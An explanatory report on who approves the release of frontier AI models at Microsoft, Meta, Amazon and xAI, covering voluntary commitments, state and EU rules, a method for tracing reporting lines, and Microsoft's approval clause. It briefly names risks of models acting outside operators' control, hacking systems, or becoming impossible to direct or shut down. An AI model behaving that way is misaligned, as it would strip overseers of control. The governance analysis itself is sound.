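# Who signs off on frontier model safety at Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

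## Safety frameworks and the rules on who must answer for them

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does about the results. These risks could kill many people or do damage on a national scale. The main ones are help with biological or chemical weapons, automated attacks on computer systems, and models that act outside their operators' control. Microsoft, Meta (the owner of Facebook), Amazon and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok) have each published a framework.

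Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a government licence before a company releases a frontier model. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a scheme for the government to scrutinise such models before release, but companies take part voluntarily, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Each company therefore decides for itself whether to release a model, and its safety framework is usually the best public evidence of who makes that decision.

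Sign-off is the power to approve or refuse a model's deployment. People who write, review or receive the evaluation report do not have sign-off if someone else can release the model over their objection. Much of the dispute about these frameworks is over whether sign-off belongs to product leadership, the executives responsible for building, releasing and making money from the models.

### The Seoul commitments

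The four companies made their first joint promise on the subject on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted for governments and AI companies. The UK government's announcement lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among the sixteen companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that day.

The companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and explain how they would keep their models below them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that they also promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. CIO Dive reported that they would aim to publish their thresholds by the next summit, in France in early 2025. All four had published a document by the time that summit met in February 2025, though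 xAI labelled its document a draft.

The Seoul commitments only briefly cover the people who would run all this. Companies are to develop and keep reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks, and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". They also commit to being publicly transparent about how they do this, with an exception for sensitive commercial information. A company can therefore meet the commitment by giving somebody the job internally, and it can argue that the exception lets it avoid naming that person publicly. No body enforces the commitments. A copy of the text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI laws and policies.

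### From test to release

Most frameworks follow the same order, from testing to capability thresholds, safeguards, residual risk and the deployment decision. Someone has to make a judgement at every stage, and the early judgements can matter more than the final one.

To test a model, a team gives it question sets and simulated tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and asks specialists to try to get harmful help from it. Some teams also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't push hard enough. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about weapons will fail a weapons test that it might pass with the refusals removed. Before there are any results, someone has already chosen which models get the full set of tests and how much effort goes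 into them.

The company then compares the results with its capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. Companies usually write thresholds in words (for example, real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon), while many tests produce numbers, so a person has to decide whether a 70% score on a virology test crosses the threshold. This is probably the most consequential judgement in the sequence, because a model that falls below the threshold typically goes forward without the heavier review. Someone who decides only that a model has not crossed the threshold may never be recorded as having approved its release.

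If the model has crossed the threshold, engineers add safeguards: refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who gets access, and protection of the model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Other staff try to break these safeguards. Someone must then judge whether they are good enough for the planned form of release. If a company publishes the weights for anyone to download, its server-side filters don't apply to the downloaded copies, and it cannot recall them.

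Residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, has no agreed unit. Under some approaches the company compares it with a fixed threshold, and under others it weighs the risk against the model's benefits. The second approach gives the decision-maker more discretion, and an executive with a revenue target will see the benefits more readily than a safety researcher will.

The last step is the deployment decision, when the company can release the model, release it to a limited group, send it back for more safeguards, or hold it. This is sign-off in the strict sense. A framework may let the decision-maker delegate the decision, so the person named in the document may not be the person who decided. A company's own staff often use a model for weeks before the public does, and a framework that requires approval only at public launch does not cover that period.

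### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and turned part of this voluntary practice into law. It covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that train models above a set amount of computing power and, with their affiliates, take in more than $500 million a year. According to the digest to the California Legislature's *SB 53*, these companies must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

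Two of the required topics concern who decides. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and whether its safeguards are adequate when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows its own processes. The law firm ZwillGen lists the framework's main contents as risk assessment, mitigation, cybersecurity and these governance controls.

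Both duties only require description, so a company could meet them by mentioning a "cross-functional review process" without giving any job title. The law's stronger requirements are that a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes and may not make materially misleading statements about that compliance, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company writes that a particular officer approves every high-risk release, then a release without that officer's approval breaches California law. A vaguer framework creates fewer obligations to breach, which unfortunately gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer it.

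The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers, and to share those reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors therefore cannot easily claim that they were not told of these dangers, even though the act gives them no part in the release decision.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally more specific about who is responsible. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 required each large developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", according to the National Law Review. Those personnel would not necessarily have had power over a launch.

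Governor Kathy Hochul then pressed for changes, reportedly threatening to veto the text or replace all of it with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) describes a compromise that adopted much of the California text but kept several of the original provisions. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks (Davis Polk, 2026).

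The 2025 bill included a duty to designate senior personnel, but that duty may not have survived. The California wording that replaced much of the bill requires governance practices but no designated person. Anyone relying on this point should check the amending bill, Assembly Bill 9449, line by line.

The duty could also return through regulation. The final act gives rulemaking and enforcement powers to the New York Department of Financial Services, which has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department's cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to appoint a chief information security officer, who must sign an annual compliance filing along with the firm's top executive. A similar rule for AI developers would be consistent with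 that approach. Davis Wright Tremaine also warns that both state laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from such models. The act does not specify who inside the company should do this, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act.

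Responsibility is the subject of the eighth commitment in the code's Safety and Security chapter, which goes into far more detail than any of the American rules. Signatories must define four kinds of responsibility and allocate them across the company. The chapter also describes an arrangement that counts as meeting the requirement:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
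- Executives who run the relevant business, such as the head of research or the head of product, own the risks and manage them.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. This person must not also be responsible for the business that produces the risk.
- An internal audit head or similar officer gives assurance that the system works.

Risk managers call this structure "lines of defence", in which one group takes the risk, another checks it, and a third audits the checking. The code thus lets product leadership own the risk but requires a separate person to monitor it. The eighth commitment does not reserve the deployment decision for the executive outside the business, so a signatory could have an independent chief risk officer who objects to a release and a head of product who ships anyway.

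*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon and Microsoft as full signatories and xAI as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter only. Meta is not on the list.

xAI said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and its copyright provisions an over-reach, as The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. Since the commitment on responsibility is in the chapter xAI did sign, its partial signature makes no difference here. Meta's objection was broader. Euronews (2025) quoted its view that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", and noted that the AI Act would bind the company regardless. A provider that stays out of the code must demonstrate compliance through other means, according to the European Commission (2025) in its questions and answers. Meta therefore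 owes the EU an account of how it controls systemic risk, but it has made no promise to put a monitor outside the product business.

Signatories give their full framework to the Commission's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only where necessary. The AI Office may therefore know names that the public does not.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short voluntary text. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI, and executives of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia also signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg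 drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft, and notes that it has no penalties or timeline.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into systems.
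2. An internal team with the power to make sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

All four layers concern checking, and none covers who approves a release. One could argue that a committee charged with getting problems fixed must be able to hold back a model until that happens, but the accord does not explicitly give it that power. The fourth layer depends on the word "independent", which the quoted text does not define. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company chooses its own examiner.

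On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in February 2027. By mid-October it had started work and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

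The dates for the accord came on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. According to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, but only "will aim to" have the board committee, which would have the most authority over executives, meet by then.

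The White House also listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI, which was among the September signatories. If SpaceX is now the party to the accord, the independent committee would presumably come from SpaceX's board, which also oversees the company's rocket and satellite businesses.

### Named person, role or neither

None of these rules requires a company to publish the name of the individual who approves a release. The 2025 New York bill came closest, by requiring companies to designate senior staff. The European code requires roles and is the only one of these rules that keeps one of those roles separate from the product business. The Seoul commitments call for roles without describing them. The White House accord calls for a team and a committee rather than individual posts. California's act and the AI Act on its own require neither a name nor a role.

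| Rule | Status | Which of the four | What it requires about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | All four | Roles, unspecified |
| California's frontier AI act | Law since January 2026 | Any that meets the size tests | Neither; a description of governance and deployment review |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 bill | Amended before taking effect | None | Designated senior staff, for compliance |
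| New York's RAISE Act, final text | Law from January 2027 | Any that meets the size tests | A framework; designation of staff not established |
| EU AI Act, without the code | Law | All four, for models with systemic risk | Neither |
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary, supports compliance with the AI Act | Microsoft, Amazon, xAI | Roles, including a monitor outside the product business |
| White House accord (2026) | Voluntary | Meta, xAI | An internal team and a board committee |

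A role can identify a person if only one employee holds it. It is much less useful when the company gives the decision to a group such as "leadership", which all of these rules allow.

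## How to find out who decides and whether they are independent

The rules let a company assign the release decision to a loosely described group, so an outsider has to work out who decides from the company's framework, staff announcements and launch history. The five steps below are one way to do this for any company and any model.

### The five steps

1. Find the verb. Look in the framework for the sentence about deployment and check what each person or group does in it. Only approval amounts to sign-off. Someone who reviews a release may only have to read the evidence, someone who recommends gives an opinion that others can reject, and someone who must be told may hear about the release after the fact. Check the object of the verb too, because an executive who approves the evaluation report or the text of the framework has not necessarily approved a launch. The term "risk owner" needs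 the same care. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal that borrows from other industries, it means the individual responsible for making sure that the company manages and mitigates a risk. That need not include the power to stop a release.

2. Name the person who held the title when the company released the model. People change jobs and companies reorganise, so today's office-holder may have had nothing to do with a model that came out a year ago. Compare the release date with the dates of appointments and departures in company announcements, regulatory filings and press reports. If these don't settle it, write "unnamed". It is tempting to fill the gap with the likeliest executive, but the missing name is itself a finding.

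3. Count the reporting steps from that person up to the nearest executive who also answers for shipping the model. The count is zero if they are the same person and one if the decision-maker works directly for that executive. The chief executive always qualifies, since he or she answers for the company's sales as well as its safety. To find the others, it helps to know how responsibility usually climbs. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, traces it from the managers of single products, through the managers of broader areas, to the executive in charge of product development or research. If the decision-maker reports straight to the board, write "none on the line" in place of a number.

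4. Check who can remove, pay, fund or overrule the decision-maker. A reporting chart leaves much of this out. For example, a safety officer may report to the company's top lawyer and still depend on the model team for testers and computing power. The Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA, has a demanding standard for comparison. In its 2020 paper on governance, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves and funds the audit plan, and meets that person without management in the room. Few safety officers are likely to have all of these protections, and each missing one is a hold that some executive has over them.

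5. Look for a launch that the person stopped, delayed or changed. The best evidence is a dated decision that product leadership opposed, with the reason for it. A delay that product leadership wanted anyway, perhaps because the model performed badly, shows very little. Finding nothing is weak evidence in either direction, since a company has little reason to announce a launch that didn't happen.

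### A worked example

Suppose a company called Corvane has published a framework with this sentence: "The safety officer approves the deployment of any model that crosses a capability threshold." Adler is Corvane's chief executive. Brook, the head of models, builds and ships them, and his bonus depends on their revenue. Castle is the general counsel, the company's top lawyer. Drummond is the safety officer, and Ellis runs the tests for dangerous capabilities.

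In April, when Corvane releases its fourth model, Drummond works in Brook's model team and Ellis works for Drummond. In June the company moves Drummond to the legal department under Castle. Ellis and the testers stay in the model team and now report to Brook. Corvane releases its fifth model in September.

| Person | Reports to in April | Steps in April | Reports to in September | Steps in September |
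|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler, chief executive | Board | 0 | Board | 0 |
| Brook, head of models | Adler | 0 | Adler | 0 |
| Castle, general counsel | Adler | 1 | Adler | 1 |
| Drummond, safety officer | Brook | 1 | Castle | 2 |
| Ellis, head of testing | Drummond | 2 | Brook | 1 |

The person with Drummond's title "approves" models, and she held that title on both dates, so she had sign-off for both. In April she reported directly to Brook, who could cut her pay, refuse her budget or dismiss her. By September she reported to Castle, who reported to Adler. Brook could no longer punish her directly, although Adler could still overrule her. The record is consistent with this change. The April model shipped on schedule, while in September Drummond held the release for three weeks, over Brook's written objection, until engineers repaired a filter on questions about biological weapons.

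The move adds only one step to Drummond's count. The more important change is that her reporting line now ends at Adler, who answers for the whole company, instead of Brook, who answers for this model's revenue. It is therefore worth recording the executive as well as the count. Ellis had a count of two in April, the same as Drummond's in September, but Ellis's boss worked for Brook, as did everyone else nearby.

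The move also reduced Ellis's count from two to one, so Drummond now relies on test results from people who work for Brook. If Ellis finds that a model has not crossed the threshold, the clause doesn't apply and Drummond has nothing to approve. An outsider who looked only at the person with sign-off would record an improvement and miss this drawback.

This result depends on whether the safety officer approves deployment or only reviews it. If the sentence had been "The head of models approves deployment after the safety officer's review", the decision-maker would be Brook, and the count would be zero in both months. Moving Drummond would then have changed only how far removed the reviewer was.

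### Common mistakes

An officer with "responsible AI" in their title may write principles, train staff and publish an annual report without ever deciding whether a model launches. Schuett's test for legal teams is also useful here. Whatever the department is called, a legal team that only writes opinions supports the people who run the business, while one with the power to decide belongs with them.

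Readers also skip over the phrase "or their delegates". If Corvane's sentence began "The safety officer or her delegate", Drummond could go on leave in September and pass the decision to Ellis. The count would drop from two to one and the line would end at Brook. Unless the framework limits who can be a delegate, requires a written record or forbids passing the decision on again, the person in the text is only the default decision-maker.

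Another common error is using a superseded text. For fifteen years, people writing about how banks check their models quoted a 2011 letter in which the Federal Reserve said that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that letter in April 2026 with one that is worded differently. AI companies revise their frameworks more often than that. The right version for a past release is the one in force on the release date, and the right version for who decides now is the latest. A dated copy is worth keeping because a company can overwrite the page.

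A procedure that has never been used has not been shown to work. If no Corvane model had crossed a threshold, the accurate entry for the clause about Drummond's approval would be "no known use." Ratings of frameworks have a similar limit because they assess only the document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks whether a company has designated people who can advise and challenge management, and it gave the xAI framework under review 0% on this criterion because the framework did not mention any. A company can score well even if those people never challenge management, and score poorly even if everybody listens to an engineer who does.

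### The case for independence

Tracing pay and reporting lines is worth doing only if decisions improve when someone outside product leadership takes part. The argument that they do improve has several premises, some better supported than others.

Product leaders gain a great deal from a release and bear only part of the harm if it goes badly. Schuett cites a 2015 critique by Arndorfer and Minto, who found that companies had historically rewarded risk-takers for putting profit ahead of caution. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* warns that short-term pressures such as deadlines are likely to sway senior managers at AI developers that have no separate risk executive. This argument draws on other industries, not on measurements of AI companies, but AI companies are probably not exempt.

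Release decisions usually require judgement about both the thresholds and the residual risk. A decision-maker who has a stake in the outcome therefore has more room to influence it than if a test gave a plain pass or fail.

The argument also assumes that pressure travels down the reporting line, so it isn't enough for the safety officer and the head of models to be different people. This could happen in two ways. Risk staff who work too closely with profit-seekers may come to share their appetite for risk, another of Arndorfer and Minto's criticisms. Managers at each level also prefer to pass good news upwards, so senior management may receive only a small part of what it needs to know.

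The remaining premise is that someone outside the line can do better. Risk managers have built this into the lines-of-defence model, which the IIA now calls the Three Lines Model. The European code's arrangement is based on it. Risk specialists, the second line, support and challenge the managers who own the risk, and internal auditors, the third, report to the board. When Schuett applied the model to AI companies, he put the research and product development executives in the first line. He had the chief risk officer, who heads the specialists, report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

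The model became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies had adopted it, although they all seemed to have internal auditors.

The current version of the Three Lines Model, dated 8 July 2026 in the IIA's *Statements of Position*, keeps the three lines. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) says the specialists should have enough organisational separation to notice patterns and emerging risks. In 2020 the IIA wrote more bluntly that specialists are never fully independent from management, whatever their reporting lines, because their challenge is part of how management decides. By that standard, Drummond would not be fully independent even in the legal department.

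The governance writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, thinks the new definition of the second line is too broad to be useful. Information security and finance now seem to belong to both of the first two lines, and he asks which decision by a board or senior manager the lines model would change. His criticism is fair when the aim is to find out who signs off on an AI model, because a "second line" label on an organisation chart doesn't show whether the person who holds it can stop anything.

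Banking supervisors are more specific about what a challenger needs. Banks use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for "effective challenge" by people who did not simply accept the developers' claims. These challengers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The guidance also mentions the conflict of interest that can arise when the groups that develop and validate a model have different incentives.

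The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. It excludes generative AI, so it does not govern frontier models even inside a bank. It also gives the checkers no veto, since a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, as long as it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and decides what controls are appropriate. The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. The consultancy KPMG reads this as a move away from rigid organisational design.

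Together, these premises support having an independent challenger but not yet an independent decision-maker, and people often confuse the two. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* even states that the chief risk officer should not make the risk decisions, so that the adviser and the decider are different people. A company could follow this advice fully and still leave sign-off with the head of models, as it could under the European code.

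The case for giving sign-off to someone outside product leadership depends on whether product leaders would dismiss sound objections often enough, and with bad enough results, to outweigh the mistakes an outsider with a veto would make. This seems plausible for the most severe risks, where the harm from a wrong release may be irreversible and a wrong delay usually costs a few weeks of revenue. But it is a judgement about how people behave under pressure, and there is little data to test it.

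Even the weaker conclusion rests more on reasoning and common practice than on results. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the lines-of-defence model reduces risk. The evidence on internal audit is somewhat better. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though a perceived fall may not mean fewer accidents. Research on AI companies has not supplied the missing evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concluded that emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management, but it left out governance to keep the review manageable.

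### Two replies

Defenders of the present arrangement can say that the head of the model team is the best person to decide. He knows what the tests measure and whether the testers pushed hard enough. He can stop a training run, drop a feature or reassign engineers to fix a filter within an afternoon. An outside officer usually sees what the model team chooses to show, and may not realise it. Schuett's survey of criticisms includes this problem and the complaint that risk specialists often lack the skill to question the people they monitor. Schuett adds that splitting ultimate responsibility between several executives can dilute it.

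This reply shows that the head of the model team has to be part of the process, and that an independent officer needs technical staff and direct access to test results. In the Corvane example, it is a good reason to move Ellis along with Drummond. But it doesn't show that the head of the model team will use his knowledge and power to stop a release when a launch is worth a great deal of money, which is the concern behind the case for independence. The best answer to that concern would be a record of launches he stopped at real cost, so the fifth step applies to product leaders as much as to safety officers.

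Independence on its own may change nothing. An officer who sits far from any product executive but has no budget, no veto and no influence over executives is independent but ineffective. She may even do harm by making everyone feel that somebody else has checked. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya on this false sense of security: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". IIA UK's *The three lines of defence* similarly states that auditors' effectiveness depends on their standing, scope and resources as well as their place in the structure, and warns that the wrong place can fatally undermine them.

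This shows that a high count of reporting steps means little without the verb and the answers about pay, funding and overruling. The obvious remedy is to give the independent officer more authority, so this is not an argument against independence.

That remedy creates a new problem. Once Drummond approves releases, she has her own decisions to defend, and by Schuett's test for lawyers she belongs with the people who run the business, whichever part of the company she sits in. Somebody else then has to check her, usually internal auditors, because they stay out of management decisions. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) recommends such a team, but accepts that it adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the individual auditors can recognise a bad practice.

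## Microsoft's approval of its own frontier models

The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* clearly states who approves a release, but it is not quite possible to identify that person by name. Microsoft still linked to this version in its latest transparency report, which covers events up to August 2026.

### The approval clause

Before a release, Microsoft's staff send a recommendation to deploy the model, along with the results of its capability tests before and after safeguards, to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)", who make the final decision on whether to approve deployment.

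This counts as sign-off because the framework uses the word "approve", applies it to a recommendation to deploy a particular model, and provides no appeal to anyone else. A refusal should therefore stop the release. If California's act covers the model, releasing it after a refusal would also break the law.

The rest of the approval rule is vaguer. The framework doesn't identify who writes the recommendation. If Microsoft AI, the division that trains the company's models, writes it, the executives receive a case prepared by people who want to release the model. The framework refers to "Executive Officers" in the plural but has no rule for disagreements between them. It also doesn't limit who can be a delegate, require a record of the delegation, or forbid delegates from passing the decision on. Nor does it define "deployment", so it is unclear whether the executives must approve a model before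 Microsoft's own staff use it or before a few customers get an early preview.

The clause gives the executives an unusual and useful duty to check that the recommendation comes from "a good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model". This makes somebody senior responsible for noticing a half-hearted test. To do this properly, they would need technical advisers from outside the model team, which the framework doesn't provide.

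### What the executives must be satisfied about

The recommendation has to argue that:

- safeguards have brought the model's risk down to low or medium
- the model's marginal benefits outweigh the residual risk
- the safeguards and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy deployment

Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy. A model is a medium weapons risk if it gives "some assistance" to a PhD-level expert working on a known threat. It is a high risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with a general science education who is trying to develop and deliver the same threat. Microsoft's framework doesn't name the person who decides when assistance becomes meaningful uplift.

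On paper, the executives can refuse a model whose risk is rated medium or below, but they have no stated power to accept a high or critical risk. If Microsoft can't reduce a high or critical rating to medium or below, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can. This is stricter than a framework that lets decision-makers weigh any level of risk against the benefits.

Benefits are weighed only after the model has reached a low or medium rating, so large benefits cannot excuse a high one. The framework doesn't define benefits, so an executive could presumably count commercial ones. The requirement for secure and trustworthy deployment is so broad that it is hard to imagine a recommendation failing on that ground alone.

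In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control (a model that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down) and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. It has not yet defined risk levels for either, so the executives can't check that these risks are low or medium. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept.

Some models never reach the executives. Microsoft first screens a model with benchmarks for general skills such as reasoning, mathematics, software engineering and planning. Only models that show frontier capabilities go on to the deeper assessment, which produces the documents the executives receive. The others stay in Microsoft's ordinary responsible AI programme. The framework doesn't specify who reads the benchmark results and decides which models go on.

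The framework is also unclear about whether executives must approve models that the deeper assessment rates as low or medium from the start. Read literally, the approval clause covers these models because it has no exception for them. But elsewhere Microsoft allows them to be released "with appropriate safeguards" and reserves further review for high and critical ratings.

### What changed from 2025 to 2026

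The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) had the same approval clause word for word. Microsoft kept the same decision-makers when it changed much of the surrounding text in response to new laws in California and New York and a new European code.

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models screened | Those that teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and any pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that frontier AI laws cover, and heavily fine-tuned models |
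| Risks tracked | Three | Five |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the model's risk |
| Use of outside testers | As appropriate | Experts independent of the model team decide |
| Discussion of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | Where appropriate | Within 30 days, if material |

The change on outside testers makes the process slightly more independent. In 2025 the model team could have decided by itself that the model didn't need outside testing. Now "internal experts who are independent from the model development team" make that decision. Microsoft doesn't say whom those experts report to, and the independence requirement applies only to decisions about testing, not to approval of the model.

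Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* says that these changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". That is hard to reconcile with dropping the six-monthly repeat of the deeper assessment. If practice didn't change, the 2025 text described it inaccurately and would have misled outsiders who relied on it. The ratings in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* have a related weakness, since that study quotes Microsoft's 2025 text and doesn't reflect the newer one.

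Both versions of the framework mention the chief responsible AI officer only once, as the person who reviews updates to Microsoft's practices under the framework before the company adopts them. She therefore has a say in the rules for approving models, but only as a reviewer. The framework doesn't give her sign-off on a model, although the executive officers could make her their delegate.

### Which models the framework covers

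The 2026 version applies to any model that falls under the frontier requirements of laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's act and New York's RAISE Act. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of Microsoft's 2025 threshold, so the 2026 version probably covers more large models.

Microsoft's current framework may not cover some smaller models. Under the 2025 text, Microsoft screened any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, whatever its size, but the framework no longer includes that trigger. A small model that is very good at one dangerous thing could now fall outside the framework if the laws don't count it as a frontier model, though it would still go through Microsoft's ordinary programme.

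Microsoft also screens any model, its own or another company's, that it has fine-tuned (trained further on new data) using more than a third of the computing power used to train the base model. When Microsoft doesn't know how much computing power went into another company's model, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Adapting a model to a customer's documents or a product's tone normally takes a tiny fraction of that.

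This leaves out most of what Microsoft does with OpenAI's models, which it sells through its Azure cloud and builds into its Copilot assistants. The executives' approval clause is best read as not applying when Microsoft puts an unmodified OpenAI model on sale. The framework's stated scope is "first party frontier model development", and the fine-tuning rule would have little purpose if every outside model were already covered. One could argue that the frontier laws bring these models under the framework, but those laws put the main duties on the developer.

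Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* says that its pre-deployment reviews included every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, Microsoft's family of small models. Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed OpenAI's models together through the Deployment Safety Board. But Microsoft's most explicit approval rule covers the models it builds itself. For years it relied on OpenAI, Anthropic and others for the most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*. Microsoft could presumably refuse to sell an outside model that it considered too dangerous, but the framework doesn't say who would decide that.

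### Who the executive officers are

The framework does not name the executive officers or define the term. In US securities law, it means a company's president, the vice-presidents in charge of its main units or functions, and others who make policy for the company. Listed companies identify theirs in their annual filings. If Microsoft uses the term in this sense, the officers it refers to are those listed in its annual report who are "responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program".

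The best clue to who approves the models is the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly to oversee the programme. Microsoft says that Brad Smith, its vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, lead the council. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (May 2023) named the same two leaders, so the arrangement has lasted at least three years. The other members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales.

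The "Executive Officers" are therefore probably Smith and Scott, though this is an inference because Microsoft doesn't name them. Microsoft says the council supports and oversees the programme, and doesn't mention model approvals among its tasks. Quarterly meetings would also be too infrequent for a company that releases several models at once, so if Smith and Scott do approve models, they must do it between meetings or through delegates.

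Smith is responsible for legal and public policy work and doesn't build models. Scott is a technology executive with AI in his title, so he may be responsible for at least some of what Microsoft ships.

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, is the executive who most clearly answers for Microsoft's own models. In January 2026 his division also included Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Names Andréa Mallard CMO*. Microsoft announced a change in Copilot's leadership in March, so his responsibility for those products may have changed. In November he was still promoting the division's new models on performance and price. Nothing suggests that Smith or Scott works for him, which is the most encouraging fact about Microsoft's arrangement.

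### The chief responsible AI officer and her office

Natasha Crampton is still Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. She signed the foreword to the 2026 transparency report, and her by-line of 1 September 2026 on the company's *responsible AI* blog page includes the title. ITU's *Natasha Crampton*, a profile by the United Nations' telecommunications agency, lists her as a vice president and says she has held the post since 2019. She leads the Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's AI policies and reviews its most sensitive uses of AI.

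Crampton's own boss is harder to establish, because Microsoft doesn't place her or her office in the chain it describes. That chain starts with "responsible AI champions" in the product groups, who work with leaders in each division. Those leaders support the corporate vice presidents on the council. Responsible AI leaders also brief the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee.

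She may work in Smith's part of the company, though the evidence is weak. Smith wrote the foreword to Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), which describes AI governance as part of the company's general system for managing risk. Her articles also appear on the same policy blog as his, but she could publish there while reporting to someone else. If the rank in the ITU profile is exact, she may also be junior to the corporate vice presidents on the council, some of whom run engineering and sales.

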